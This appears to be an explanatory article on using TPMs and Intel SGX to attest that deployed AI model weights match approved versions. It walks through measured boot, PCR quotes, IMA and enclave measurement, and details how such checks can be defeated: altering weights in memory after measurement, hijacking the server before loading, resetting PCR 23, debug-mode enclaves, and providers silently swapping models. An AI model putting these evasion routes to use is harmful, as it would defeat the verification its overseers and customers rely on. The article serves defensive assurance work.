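# Trusted Platform Modules and Intel SGX as hardware roots of trust for verifying model parameters at runtime

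## What does it mean to verify a model's weights at runtime?

Verifying a model's weights at runtime means checking that an AI system, while it answers requests, is computing with the learned numbers that somebody approved. The people who want this check, such as cloud customers or auditors, are usually somewhere else and cannot open the machine. Often the machine's owner is the party they want to check. Two kinds of hardware can supply evidence for them. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that records what software a machine has loaded and signs that record. Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a feature of certain Intel processors that runs a program in protected memory and signs a statement identifying that program.

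Runtime verification is meant to address threats from both intruders and model providers. Sharif's 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, lists "silent model degradation" as one threat, in which a company that sells access to a model swaps in a less capable one without telling its customers. Customers see only the model's output, and for most requests a cheaper model's output looks much the same.

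### Weights, digests and signatures

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents a common format for storing weights on disk. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor (a grid of numbers) with its number type, shape, and start and end positions, and the rest of the file is raw values. A tensor of 16-bit numbers with shape 1 × 16 × 256 takes up 8,192 bytes. Nothing in the file shows whether a value is correct, and the library does not even reject entries that are not valid numbers. The files can also be very large. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4 Pro model, which would fill 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights" and warns that an attacker who tampers with them can have a considerable effect.

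A verifier therefore needs a short value that can stand in for a very long file. A cryptographic hash function produces one, called a digest, which has a fixed length. The US standards institute NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015) specifies SHA-256, which accepts inputs up to about a million times the size of V4 Pro and returns a 256-bit digest. Any change to the input will, with very high probability, change the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Because the digest depends on the file's exact bytes, two files with identical weights can have different digests. For example, Safetensors permits spaces at the end of the header, and adding them changes the digest. So does rounding the model's numbers to save memory. A mismatch therefore proves that two files differ, but not that anyone acted maliciously.

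A single digest is awkward in one respect: to check any part of the file, a verifier has to hash all of it. A Merkle tree gets round this. Cut the file into blocks, take the digest of each, join neighbouring digests in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one digest remains, the root. For four blocks with digests h1 to h4,

root = H( H(h1 ‖ h2) ‖ H(h3 ‖ h4) )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. Someone who holds the root and wants to check block 3 alone needs that block plus two digests, h4 and H(h1 ‖ h2). The number of extra digests grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks. V4 Pro's 1.6 terabytes in one-megabyte blocks would make 1.6 million blocks, and checking one of them would take 21 digests, or 672 bytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes building such trees in parallel for pieces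 of a model that run to several gigabytes.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a digest or root, which the digest or root alone cannot show. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer usually computes a digest of the data and runs the signing algorithm on that digest with the private key, and anyone can then check the result with the public key. The private key must stay secret because anyone who steals it can produce valid signatures on any data.

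### Why a machine cannot vouch for itself

An obvious way to use these tools is to have the server compute the digest of its own weights and send it, signed, with every answer. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, considers a similar design in which the operator registers the model's digest on a blockchain and the server signs each response together with the digest. The paper acknowledges that a compromised server can still run a different model, but says this should produce a detectable discrepancy if the attacker cannot forge the registered digest. That seems too optimistic, because an intruder who controls the server can copy the registered digest into each response and sign with the key the server already uses.

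An intruder can defeat this check even if the client adds a random challenge. The client can send a fresh random number and ask for the digest of that number joined to the weights, so that the server cannot reuse an old reply. But the intruder can keep an untouched copy of the approved file, compute the correct reply from it, and serve answers from another model. Anyone who controls the machine can also replace whatever program does the checking.

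So the part that measures must be out of reach of the software it measures. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, takes as a basic assumption that isolation must stop the measured environment from forging evidence about itself. Something else must protect the measuring part, and this chain of protection ends at a root of trust, which NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The TPM standard, as quoted in AKIT's dictionary entry *root of trust*, defines it as a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". Relying on a root of trust therefore means relying on its manufacturer, and users cannot tell from the device's messages whether that trust is misplaced.

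In this field, measurement means taking the digest of code or data and recording it where later software cannot alter it. Attestation is signed evidence of such measurements, sent to a party that judges it. RFC 9334 defines the roles involved. If a hospital wants to send patient notes to a model on a cloud company's server, the server is the attester because it produces the evidence. An auditing service acts as the verifier, which appraises the evidence, and the hospital is the relying party because it acts on the verifier's result. The model's developer supplies reference values, which are the digests the verifier should expect, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the key that signs the evidence.

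An exchange begins when the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the reply as

σ = Sign(Hash(Code), nonce)

with a signing key that the hardware protects. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is its own (which rules out a replay of some older statement) and compares the digest with the reference value. As written, the formula covers code. Weights enter only if some measured program takes their digest too, and Birkholz and colleagues describe the kind of chain that makes this possible: read-only firmware measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can go on to measure an application. For weights the chain needs one more link.

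The verifier must also be able to withhold something when attestation fails. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM specification, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs attestations that nobody reads.

### Four checks and the gap after them

"We verified the weights" can refer to four different checks.

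A check at download compares the files that arrived with the files the developer published. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for this check. It lists every file in the package, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), with a digest for each file and one signature over the whole list. A valid signature shows that the package came from the expected publisher and that nobody has altered it since signing, but it does not show which file the server later opens.

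A load-time check hashes the weights as the serving program reads them into memory, and the system may rely on that digest long afterward. Duddu and He's system, which runs language models over several parties' private data, hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result in the evidence for every later answer. This is sensible because rehashing a large model for each answer would be very slow, but it assumes that the weights don't change after loading.

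Repeated checks during operation remove part of that assumption. *AttestLLM* (2025), a scheme for language models that run on users' own devices, puts a timer inside protected hardware. The timer periodically triggers a test of a few layers, which the protected code picks at random so that an attacker cannot prepare for them. If no reply arrives in time, the application stops. The test looks for a watermark, a pattern planted in the weights beforehand, whereas other schemes compare digests. A change in a layer outside the sample goes undetected until a later round picks that layer.

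The per-answer check ties one output to one model. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a client who wants assurance that the answer came from the requested model and that the provider did not route the request to a smaller one. A load check cannot provide this assurance, because the approved weights may be in memory and correctly measured while a smaller model produces the answer. Sharif's draft likewise treats signing weights, attesting a deployment and signing each output as separate steps.

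Weights can always change between the time they are checked and the time a computation uses them. The security literature calls this gap TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". If a server checks its model only at loading and then runs for a month, the gap grows to a month. Birkholz and colleagues accept that no protocol removes the gap, since a machine's state might change immediately after it generates evidence. They aim only for evidence recent enough for the verifier to accept. A nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The signed measurement may date from startup, so a verifier can receive a one-second-old signature over a three-week-old digest. Chantasantitam and colleagues likewise criticize existing systems for attesting machine-learning workloads because their evidence is a static snapshot.

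### Four attackers

Which checks are worth paying for depends on the attacker.

The file swapper can write to the model repository or the server's disk but does not control the running machine. This attacker is the easiest to stop. A check at download detects a file swapped in transit, and a check at load detects one swapped later on disk.

The operating-system attacker has full administrative control of the operating system or the hypervisor, the software beneath it that runs virtual machines. This attacker may be an intruder, the cloud company, or the model provider itself. It can rewrite the memory of any ordinary program, or give the checker one file and the model another, so checks done purely in software fail.

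The memory attacker changes the weights after loading and leaves the file alone. One way to do this is through the serving program. Chantasantitam and colleagues point to vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard machine-learning libraries, and in loading from pickle, an older file format that can run arbitrary code when a program opens it. They assume that an attacker who executes code inside the protected environment, where barriers against outside access no longer help, can manipulate any code or data there that lacks its own protection. The other way is through a hardware fault that flips bits in a memory chip without any program writing to that location.

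A physical attacker can tap the wiring between processor and memory, disturb the power supply, or open the chip. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of scope, which makes sense when the threat is a remote intruder. Birkholz and colleagues note that possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust only devices in a secure place, such as the verifier's own premises. That advice is hard to follow with AI services, because a provider that runs its own data centre is the party being checked and also controls physical access to the machines.

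### Integrity, confidentiality and safety

Integrity means that the weights are the approved ones, while confidentiality concerns who can read them. *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, borrows NIST's definition of integrity as the property that nobody has altered or destroyed data "in an unauthorized manner". Some weights need integrity but not confidentiality. DeepSeek releases the V4 weights under an open licence, for example, but a hospital that uses them still wants to know that nobody has changed them. Checking integrity also doesn't reveal whether someone has copied a secret model, because copying leaves the weights and their digest unchanged. In RFC 9334's machine-learning example, which concerns confidentiality, a manufacturer releases a model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation.

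Integrity depends on confidentiality in one place, the attestation key. If the key leaks, an attacker can sign evidence for any digest, so an attack that only reads memory can still defeat an integrity check.

A matching digest shows that the weights are the same bytes used to compute the reference value, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. If the developer trained the model on poisoned data, the reference digest will be that of the poisoned model, and a server running it will pass every check above. Sharif cites a 2025 finding that roughly 250 poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a language model. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software digest becomes meaningful only once it is tied to "something real like an audit". For weights, the equivalent would be an evaluation of the model, and the digest would show that the deployed model is the one that was evaluated.

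### How a TPM and SGX differ

A TPM records measurements that another component must supply, as Birkholz and colleagues explain. The Trusted Computing Group's introductory page, *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, describes the TPM less exactly, as collecting information about startup and analysing whether the system is in the expected state. The TPM keeps a record that software can add to but cannot freely rewrite, and it signs that record. It does not control main memory, so an attacker who controls the operating system can alter the weights after loading without changing the record.

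SGX also produces a signed digest, and the processor isolates the running program in a protected region called an enclave. Other software, including the operating system, cannot read or modify the enclave's contents. The operating-system attacker therefore cannot directly access weights inside it, but a bug in the enclave's own code can still give the memory attacker access.

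## What does a TPM prove about a machine and its weights?

A TPM signs a compressed history of the digests that software has sent it since the machine last started. It keeps that history in platform configuration registers (PCRs), each holding one digest. A PC has 24 PCRs, numbered from 0. On many servers the TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, and the main processor can change its contents only by sending it commands.

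### Each stage measures the next

When a machine powers on or resets, its processor first runs a small piece of firmware that the manufacturer stores on the board. Nothing measures this code before it runs, so Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) requires that only means under the manufacturer's control can change it. The specification also requires each program to measure the next one before handing over control, by taking the next program's digest and sending it to the TPM. This process is called measured boot. On some Intel servers, measurement starts one step earlier. The processor checks and measures a signed module from Intel, which then measures the first firmware.

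The chain then runs through the rest of the firmware, the boot manager and the operating system's kernel, in that order. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents a widely used open-source firmware, lists PCR 0 for firmware code, PCR 2 for drivers, PCR 4 for the boot manager and PCR 7 for secure boot settings. PCRs 8 to 15 belong to the operating system, and the specification lets the operating system's supplier decide how to use them. GRUB, a common Linux bootloader, uses PCR 8 for the commands it executes and the options it passes to the kernel, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*. Those options matter because they can switch off security features in an otherwise approved kernel.

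A TPM's measurements can be trusted only if the first code the machine runs works correctly. If that code fails to initialize the TPM, later code could initialize it instead and record false measurements in clean registers. The specification therefore calls for the first code to respond to such a failure by cutting off access to the TPM until the next power cycle or, if it can't, by disabling or rebooting the machine.

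### The extend rule

Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the new digest to the old contents and hashes the result:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ digest)

Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine measures a bootloader with digest a, then a kernel with digest k. The register ends up holding

H( H(0 ‖ a) ‖ k )

Measuring the same two programs in the opposite order gives H( H(0 ‖ k) ‖ a ), which is a different value, so a PCR's value depends on both the measurements and their order.

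The rule also prevents anyone from erasing an entry. Suppose an attacker's bootloader, with digest x, ran first, so the register holds H(0 ‖ x). To hide this, the attacker would need a digest d for which H( H(0 ‖ x) ‖ d ) equals the approved value. Nobody can feasibly find one with SHA-256, and extending the register further doesn't make it easier. Only a reset returns the register to zero. The specification forbids resetting the TPM without also resetting the processor, so that the machine starts again from its first firmware. However, attackers with physical access have sometimes managed to reset the TPM alone.

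This protection covers PCRs 0 to 15. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists PCR 16 as a debugging register and PCR 23 as one for applications, and ordinary software can reset both while the machine runs. PCR 23 alone would be a poor place to record a model's digest, because an intruder could load a different model, let the server measure it correctly, then reset the register and extend it with the approved digest.

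A register stays the same size however many digests go into it. The main processor hashes large files because the TPM is slow.

A program with access to the TPM can extend PCR 14 with any 32 bytes, including the digest of a file it never loaded, because the extend rule does not check that a new entry is true.

### Measured boot and secure boot

Many machines combine measured boot with secure boot, in which each stage checks a signature on the next and refuses to run it if the check fails. In measured boot, each stage records the next stage's digest and can run it whatever the digest is. A machine with only measured boot can therefore start a malicious kernel, but the kernel's digest will be in the record for a verifier to find.

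Secure boot works without a verifier, but it gives a remote party no evidence of what booted. It also accepts anything with a valid signature, including an old kernel with a known security hole, unless someone has revoked it. Measured boot identifies the exact version, so a verifier can reject the old kernel and accept its successor. Measured boot also records the secure boot policy in PCR 7, so a verifier can check whether the machine was enforcing signatures when it started.

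### The log, the keys and the quote

A PCR value is hard to interpret by itself because one digest may stand for dozens of measurements. Firmware therefore keeps an event log in ordinary memory that lists every measurement in order. An attacker can edit this log, but anyone can detect the change by starting from zero and applying the extend rule to each entry, because an edited log will not produce the value in the register. As the Trusted Computing Group explains, the PCRs are used to validate the log, which supplies the detail.

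The verifier also needs to know that the register values came from a real TPM. Each TPM derives an endorsement key from a secret seed it holds, and the manufacturer can certify that key. The endorsement key is unique to the chip, and using it everywhere would let outsiders link all of a machine's activity, so a second key, the attestation key, signs the evidence.

A certificate authority can link the attestation key to the endorsement key without seeing either private key. It encrypts a random challenge so that only the chip with the certified endorsement key can recover it, and it names the attestation key in the encrypted package. The TPM releases the challenge only if it also holds that attestation key. When the authority receives the correct challenge back, it issues a certificate for the attestation key. The machine's maker can also certify that this TPM is in this machine.

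Software might still write a false statement in the right format and submit it to the TPM for signing. To prevent this, the TPM starts each of its own statements with a fixed header and will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the same header. A large enough quantum computer could also forge the signatures in common use today. Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announced support for quantum-resistant endorsement and attestation keys in version 185 of the TPM standard, but existing chips will take years to replace.

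The signed statement is called a quote, and a full exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and a list of the PCRs it wants to see.
2. The TPM signs a statement that contains the nonce, a digest of those PCRs, and a count of how often the TPM has reset.
3. The machine sends back the quote, the event log and the certificates.
4. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature, the header and the nonce.
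5. It replays the log and confirms that the result matches the quoted digest.
6. It compares each log entry with its reference values and decides whether to trust the machine.

Step 5 needs care on a running system because the machine may add log entries after the TPM has signed the quote. *IMA Event Log*, part of the IMA documentation, covers the Linux file log described below and tells verifiers to replay the log until the calculated value matches the quote. A mismatch may not mean an attack. Dasharo, a firmware project, points out that bootloaders add their own entries, so a failure to reconstruct some PCRs does not necessarily indicate a firmware problem.

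Step 6 is easier for firmware than for weights. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification Version 1.1 Revision 11* (2024) defines a standard file in which PC makers can publish the values a verifier should expect. Trzupek, in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a 2026 presentation from the certificate company DigiCert, says standards bodies still have to define an equivalent format for weights.

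### Measuring files on Linux

Firmware and bootloaders measure nothing after the kernel takes over, so something else must measure the weight files. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can measure them. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, the kernel checks each file that a program opens against a policy. If a rule applies, the kernel computes the file's digest, adds an entry to a log and extends PCR 10. The log's first entry is a digest of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the log to the preceding boot. IMA also has an enforcing mode, called appraisal, which blocks access to a file with the wrong digest or signature, much as secure boot blocks boot stages that fail verification.

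A default policy may miss the weights. *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*, from the Linux distribution openEuler, lists one built-in policy that measures files that are executed or mapped, and a broader one that also measures files opened with administrator rights. A model server usually runs under an ordinary account and reads its weights as data, so both policies can miss them. An administrator who wants the weights in the log should add a rule for them, such as one that measures every file owned by the model server's account.

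Even with such a rule, an IMA entry shows only that some program opened the file. A server could open the approved weights, close them and load another model. The other model's file would also appear in the log if the rule covers it, so a verifier has to look for unexpected weight files as well as the expected one. By default, IMA also does not record the same measurement twice, so a server that loads model A, then model B, then model A again produces the same log as one that loads A, then B, and stays on B.

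IMA logs a violation when one program has a file open for writing while another has it open for reading, since the contents may then differ from what was measured. But its documentation puts attacks on memory out of scope, including changes to a memory-mapped file, which a program accesses through its address space instead of copying it in. Many model loaders map weight files this way because it is fast. Once a program has opened the file, changes to its contents in memory are not recorded in PCR 10.

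Linux can start a new kernel without going back through the firmware. PCR 10 and the other registers then keep the old kernel's measurements, so a verifier needs the logs from both kernels to interpret the quote.

### Late launch

With measured boot, a verifier has to judge every firmware component and driver that ran since power-on. Late launch starts a new chain of measurements on a running machine. In Intel's version, Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), the operating system issues a special instruction, and the processor resets PCRs 17 to 22 and measures a signed Intel module. That module checks the machine against the owner's policy and measures the hypervisor or kernel about to start. Intel SecL, software for attesting servers in data centres, lists the hypervisor under PCR 18 and, on Linux machines, the operating system under PCR 19.

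Ordinary software cannot fake such a launch by extending the same registers. The registers contain all ones at power-on, and only the launch instruction sets them to zeros, so extending them without that instruction produces a different value.

The old and new chains share only the TPM, so a verifier can assess the launched kernel without first approving all the firmware. This does not provide stronger assurance about the weights, because the launched software still has to measure them and can still have bugs.

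### Sealing a key to the registers

Sealing lets the TPM enforce a condition locally, whereas a quote leaves the decision to a remote verifier. OpenSecurityTraining defines sealing as encrypting data so that only the same machine can decrypt it, with optional conditions on the PCRs. A model owner can encrypt the weight file and seal the decryption key to the PCR values of an approved system. If someone boots the machine with a different kernel, the PCR values will differ, so the TPM will not decrypt the key and the weights will remain unreadable.

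Sealing uses the final PCR values and ignores the log, so the TPM either releases the key or does not. This makes sealing fragile, because a routine firmware update changes a PCR and the machine can no longer decrypt its own model. With TPM 2.0, the owner can avoid this by sealing the key to a policy that accepts any PCR values signed by a trusted party, who signs the new values before each update.

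Sealing can protect a secret better if it also limits when the secret can be unsealed. When firmware hands over to the operating system, it extends a marker into its PCRs. The Trusted Computing Group describes how firmware can seal a secret to the PCR value from before the marker, so that nothing running afterwards can unseal it. A model loader could do the same by unsealing its key and then extending the register with an arbitrary value. But the key would still be in main memory, where an intruder who controls the operating system can read it.

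### Two early systems for models

Mithril Security, a startup, built two systems that put a model's digest into a TPM. One of them, BlindLlama, was meant to let customers send private data to a language model. According to BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, the machine records the usual boot measurements, and the server then extends PCRs with digests of its own code, the weights and the TLS certificate that identifies it in encrypted connections. Before connecting, the client checks the attestation key, the quote's signature and finally the digests.

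The quote also includes the digest of the server's TLS certificate, which lets the client check that its connection ends at the machine that produced the quote. Without the digest, the quote would show only that some machine has the approved weights. The certificate also matters for freshness, because the documented procedure has the server place its quote in a proof file for clients and mentions no nonce from the client. If the server creates a new certificate key at every boot and never releases it, an old proof file becomes useless after a restart, but if the key survives the restart, someone could pair the old file with new software.

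AICert applies the same tools to training. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes a fixed base image that outsiders can audit and that the TPM measures piece by piece at boot. AICert then downloads the starting model and other inputs and extends their digests into PCR 14. After training, it extends the digests of the outputs, including the new weights, into PCR 8. One quote over these registers links the software, the inputs and the finished weights. A serving machine can later measure its weight file, and a matching digest links the deployed model to that training run.

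Users have to do part of the checking themselves, because AICert's library has the correct values for the base image but not for PCRs 8, 14 and 15, which differ with each training run. PCR 8 is harder to check on a machine that boots with GRUB, which uses the same register for its command lines. The value then depends on those commands as well as on the weights, and a user needs the log to separate them. The documentation also tells users to compare some input files by SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same digest in 2017. A dishonest developer could prepare a clean and a poisoned training file with the same SHA-1 digest and show auditors the clean one.

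Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, present AICert as a proof of concept that worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with public data, and for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). No third party had audited it. Millet reports the same restriction to fine-tuning in *AICert v1.0*. Aguirre and Millet also say that a verifier can confirm that training introduced no backdoors. This claim is too strong, because the files that the digests identify may themselves contain a backdoor. They acknowledge as a limitation that the project does not yet detect poisoned models or datasets.

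### A worked example

Take a machine with a base image that contains its operating system and model server, and call the image's digest b. The weight file has digest w. To keep the example short, let both go into one register that starts at zero. After boot the register holds

P1 = H(0 ‖ b)

and after the server has measured and loaded the weights it holds

P2 = H(P1 ‖ w) = H( H(0 ‖ b) ‖ w )

The verifier gets b from an auditor and w from the model's developer, computes P2, and waits for a quote.

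If one bit of the weight file changes on disk before loading, the file has a new digest, w′, and the register ends at H(P1 ‖ w′), which does not equal P2. The verifier rejects the machine and can see from the log that the base image matched and the weight file did not.

Now suppose we restore the file, restart the machine, and let it load the approved weights, then change the same bit in main memory. No program sends the TPM a new digest, so the register stays at P2. If the verifier asks for another quote with a fresh nonce, the TPM will sign P2 again. The signature will be valid and the nonce correct, so the verifier will accept a machine that is running altered weights.

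An attacker can also interfere with the measuring program. If the attacker installs a modified server that loads other weights but extends the register with w, the base image's digest changes to b′ and the attack fails. The attacker could instead leave the image unchanged and exploit a bug to take over the approved server after boot but before it loads the model. By then b is already in the register, so when the attacker extends it with w, the result is P2.

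| Change | Register value | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | H( H(0 ‖ b) ‖ w ) | Accept |
| One bit in the file, before loading | H( H(0 ‖ b) ‖ w′ ) | Reject |
| One bit in memory, after loading | H( H(0 ‖ b) ‖ w ) | Accept, wrongly |
| Modified server that reports w | H( H(0 ‖ b′) ‖ w ) | Reject |
| Approved server, hijacked before loading, that reports w | H( H(0 ‖ b) ‖ w ) | Accept, wrongly |

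Both wrong decisions occur because the TPM is passive and cannot check whether the digest it receives belongs to the model in use. A quote proves that software sent these digests to a genuine TPM, in this order, since the last reset. To conclude that the machine is running the approved weights, a verifier must also assume that every program in the chain measured accurately and that nobody changed the weights afterwards. Repeated measurement would not remove the first assumption, because the measuring program would still be outside the TPM's protection.

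### Virtual TPMs

Customers who rent a virtual machine usually get a virtual TPM, a program that behaves like the chip. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer one. The hypervisor keeps it in memory that the customer's virtual machine cannot reach, so an intruder in that machine's operating system is no more able to tamper with it than with a real chip. But the hypervisor can read the virtual TPM's keys and rewrite its registers, so whoever controls the hypervisor can produce a valid quote for any history.

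A virtual TPM's evidence is therefore only as trustworthy as the cloud provider. It is still useful if a hospital wants to check a startup that rents its servers from Amazon, because the startup does not control the hypervisor. But if the cloud company runs the model itself, it is vouching for its own conduct. AICert relies on a virtual TPM, so Mithril Security's claim that it gives "irrefutable proof of model provenance" is too strong.

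Even a customer who trusts the cloud company needs proof that the attestation key belongs to one of its virtual TPMs. BlindLlama's documentation warned that Azure provided no signed endorsement of the key. Without one, a client could not distinguish a genuine key from one that an attacker had generated in ordinary software. Mithril Security's AICert pages, however, describe a signing key that the cloud provider verifies.

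Running the virtual TPM inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that other software cannot read or change, can remove the need to trust the provider's hypervisor. The processor signs a statement that covers the virtual TPM's code and its attestation key, and the verifier checks this statement before checking the TPM quote. The verifier then mainly has to trust the processor's manufacturer. This works only if the virtual TPM itself is inside the TEE, which a customer should check before relying on it.

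### Older devices with a TPM and no TEE

Many machines that run models are too old to have a TEE. Trzupek gives the example of a hospital's MRI scanner with a diagnostic model. The hospital may have installed it years ago and cannot easily take it offline, and the US regulator cleared it as a fixed configuration. For a scanner with a TPM, Trzupek proposes recording its PCR values once, covering everything from firmware to application, while it is in a known good state, and using them as reference values. The weights stay encrypted on disk, and a remote service releases the key only when a new quote matches those values.

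This method suits a device whose configuration rarely changes, because its PCR values stay the same. But if someone tampered with the scanner before the first recording, the altered state becomes the reference and passes every later check. Comparing the first recording with the manufacturer's values would help, if the manufacturer can still supply them.

Trzupek suggests that a regulator could confirm that a model is the cleared version by comparing the digest in the attestation with the cleared version's digest. On a scanner without a TEE, this comparison identifies only the file that the device loaded.

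A failed check also has different consequences in a hospital than in a data centre, since shutting down the model during a procedure could harm the patient. Trzupek recommends enforcing the check at boot and when releasing the key, repeating it between procedures, and defining a safe reduced mode for when the check fails.

For devices that lack even a TPM, Trzupek suggests a software or virtual TPM. A software TPM that runs under the operating system it reports on adds little protection against an intruder in that system, who can copy the TPM's signing key. The last resort is to derive a key from the identity certificate the device received at manufacture, but Trzupek acknowledges that this proves only the state of the files.

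## What does an Intel SGX enclave prove?

An SGX quote shows that a genuine Intel processor, at a known patch level, built an enclave with a particular initial content, and that code running in that enclave attached up to 64 bytes of its own data. The processor hashes the enclave's memory itself, rather than accepting whatever digest software sends it as a TPM does, so nobody can load one program and record the digest of another. The quote identifies a model's weights only if they were part of the initial content, or if the enclave's code hashed them correctly later.

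### How the processor isolates an enclave

The processor keeps enclaves in a reserved part of memory called the enclave page cache (EPC), made up of 4-kilobyte pages. In its processor manual, Intel (2016) describes a table that no software can access, with one entry per EPC page. Each entry records which enclave owns the page, the address where that enclave may use it, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it.

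Every memory access first goes through page tables, which the operating system fills in to translate a program's addresses into physical ones. If the physical address lies in the EPC, the processor then checks its own table. Software outside the enclave that tries to read the page may get all ones or encrypted data, and its writes may have no effect. Enclave code, however, can read and write the ordinary memory of the program around it, which is how it receives requests and returns answers.

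Enclave data is unencrypted in the processor's caches, where only these access checks protect it. The processor encrypts the data when it leaves the chip for main memory, so someone who taps the wiring sees ciphertext. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) points out that encryption does not separate enclaves from one another, since they all share a key.

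Johnson and colleagues at Intel also explain how server processors stop software from reaching enclave memory through a second address for the same physical location. Each line of memory carries an extra bit that records whether the last write came through the protected path. Ordinary software that reads a protected line gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. These measures protect against software, but server processors since 2021 no longer detect when a physical attacker alters or replays the encrypted contents of memory.

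### What the operating system still controls

*Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, says SGX is meant for computers on which all privileged software, including the kernel and the hypervisor, may be malicious. That software still decides when the enclave runs, fills in the page tables, moves pages in and out of the enclave page cache (EPC), and delivers every file and network message.

A malicious operating system might swap the page table entries for two enclave pages, so that code looking for one layer's weights would find another's. The processor raises a fault because the address in use doesn't match the one in its own table. The operating system also cannot make a read-only page writable. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, the processor's permissions are separate from the page tables and can only add restrictions to them.

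When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the enclave's registers inside the enclave and puts dummy values in their place before the operating system takes over. The operating system can later resume the enclave where it stopped, or enter it at one of a fixed set of entry points.

If the EPC fills up, the operating system can move pages, including those that hold model weights, to ordinary memory. The processor first encrypts each page and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that nobody can compute without a secret key. It also keeps a version number for the page in the EPC. When the page comes back, the processor checks the MAC and the version number, so the operating system cannot change the page or substitute an older copy without being detected.

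The operating system can still refuse to run the enclave. It can also watch page faults to learn which memory pages the enclave accesses, which leaks information about the computation. It can give the enclave false data too. An enclave that reads weights from disk gets them through the operating system, so it has to check them itself.

### Building an enclave

An ordinary program, with the kernel's help, assembles the enclave from outside. *SinClave* (2023), a paper on giving each enclave a unique identity, calls this program the starter and places it outside the trusted components. The starter relies on four processor instructions:

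1. ECREATE sets the enclave's size and attributes and starts a SHA-256 computation.
2. EADD copies one page from ordinary memory into the EPC and adds the page's type, position and permissions to the computation.
3. EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of the page's content, so a full page needs 16 calls.
4. EINIT finishes the computation, stores the result as MRENCLAVE and lets the enclave run.

After EINIT, the processor refuses any further EADD or EEXTEND for that enclave, so MRENCLAVE cannot change while the enclave exists.

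*MAGE* (2020), a paper on enclaves that attest one another, sets out the records that go into the hash. Each is a 64-byte block that begins with the name of the instruction. The ECREATE block includes the enclave's size, and the EADD block gives the page's position relative to the start of the enclave. For an enclave with a single page, whose content consists of chunks c1 to c16,

MRENCLAVE = H( create ‖ add ‖ e1 ‖ c1 ‖ e2 ‖ c2 ‖ … ‖ e16 ‖ c16 )

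where H is SHA-256 and each e is a short record of the position of the chunk that follows it. A change to one bit of content, to a page's permissions or to the order of the pages gives a different MRENCLAVE. Anyone who has the same files and knows the build order can compute the expected value, even on a machine without SGX.

EEXTEND is optional. If the software building the enclave adds a page without calling it, MRENCLAVE covers the page's position and permissions but not its content. A developer might skip it for the weights to speed up loading, since an 8-gigabyte model fills about two million pages and would need about 31 million calls. The resulting MRENCLAVE would be the same for any weights of that size. A verifier should therefore find out how the developer produced the reference value, or compute it independently.

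If the machine's operator changes one weight in a fully measured enclave before EADD copies it, EINIT fails because the enclave no longer matches the MRENCLAVE in the structure the developer signed. But the operator can sign the altered enclave with a different key. Processor registers restrict who may authorize enclaves, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, Linux sets them to match whichever key signed the enclave, so the altered enclave starts normally. A remote verifier will still reject it because its MRENCLAVE is wrong, so the protection comes from the verifier and not from the launch check.

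The verifier must also check whether the enclave is in debug mode, in which a debugger outside the enclave can read and write its data. According to Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*, attestation reports the execution mode but does not measure it. A debug enclave can therefore have the approved MRENCLAVE while the operator edits its weights, and only a separate flag in the quote indicates debug mode.

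### MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER

Besides MRENCLAVE, which identifies one exact build, the processor stores MRSIGNER, which identifies the enclave's signer by the SHA-256 digest of their public key. The signer also gives the enclave a product number and a security version number, which goes up when a release fixes a security problem. The quote includes both numbers.

A verifier that relies on MRSIGNER can accept new releases without collecting a new reference value for each. But as with secure boot, it will also accept old releases with known bugs unless it sets a minimum security version.

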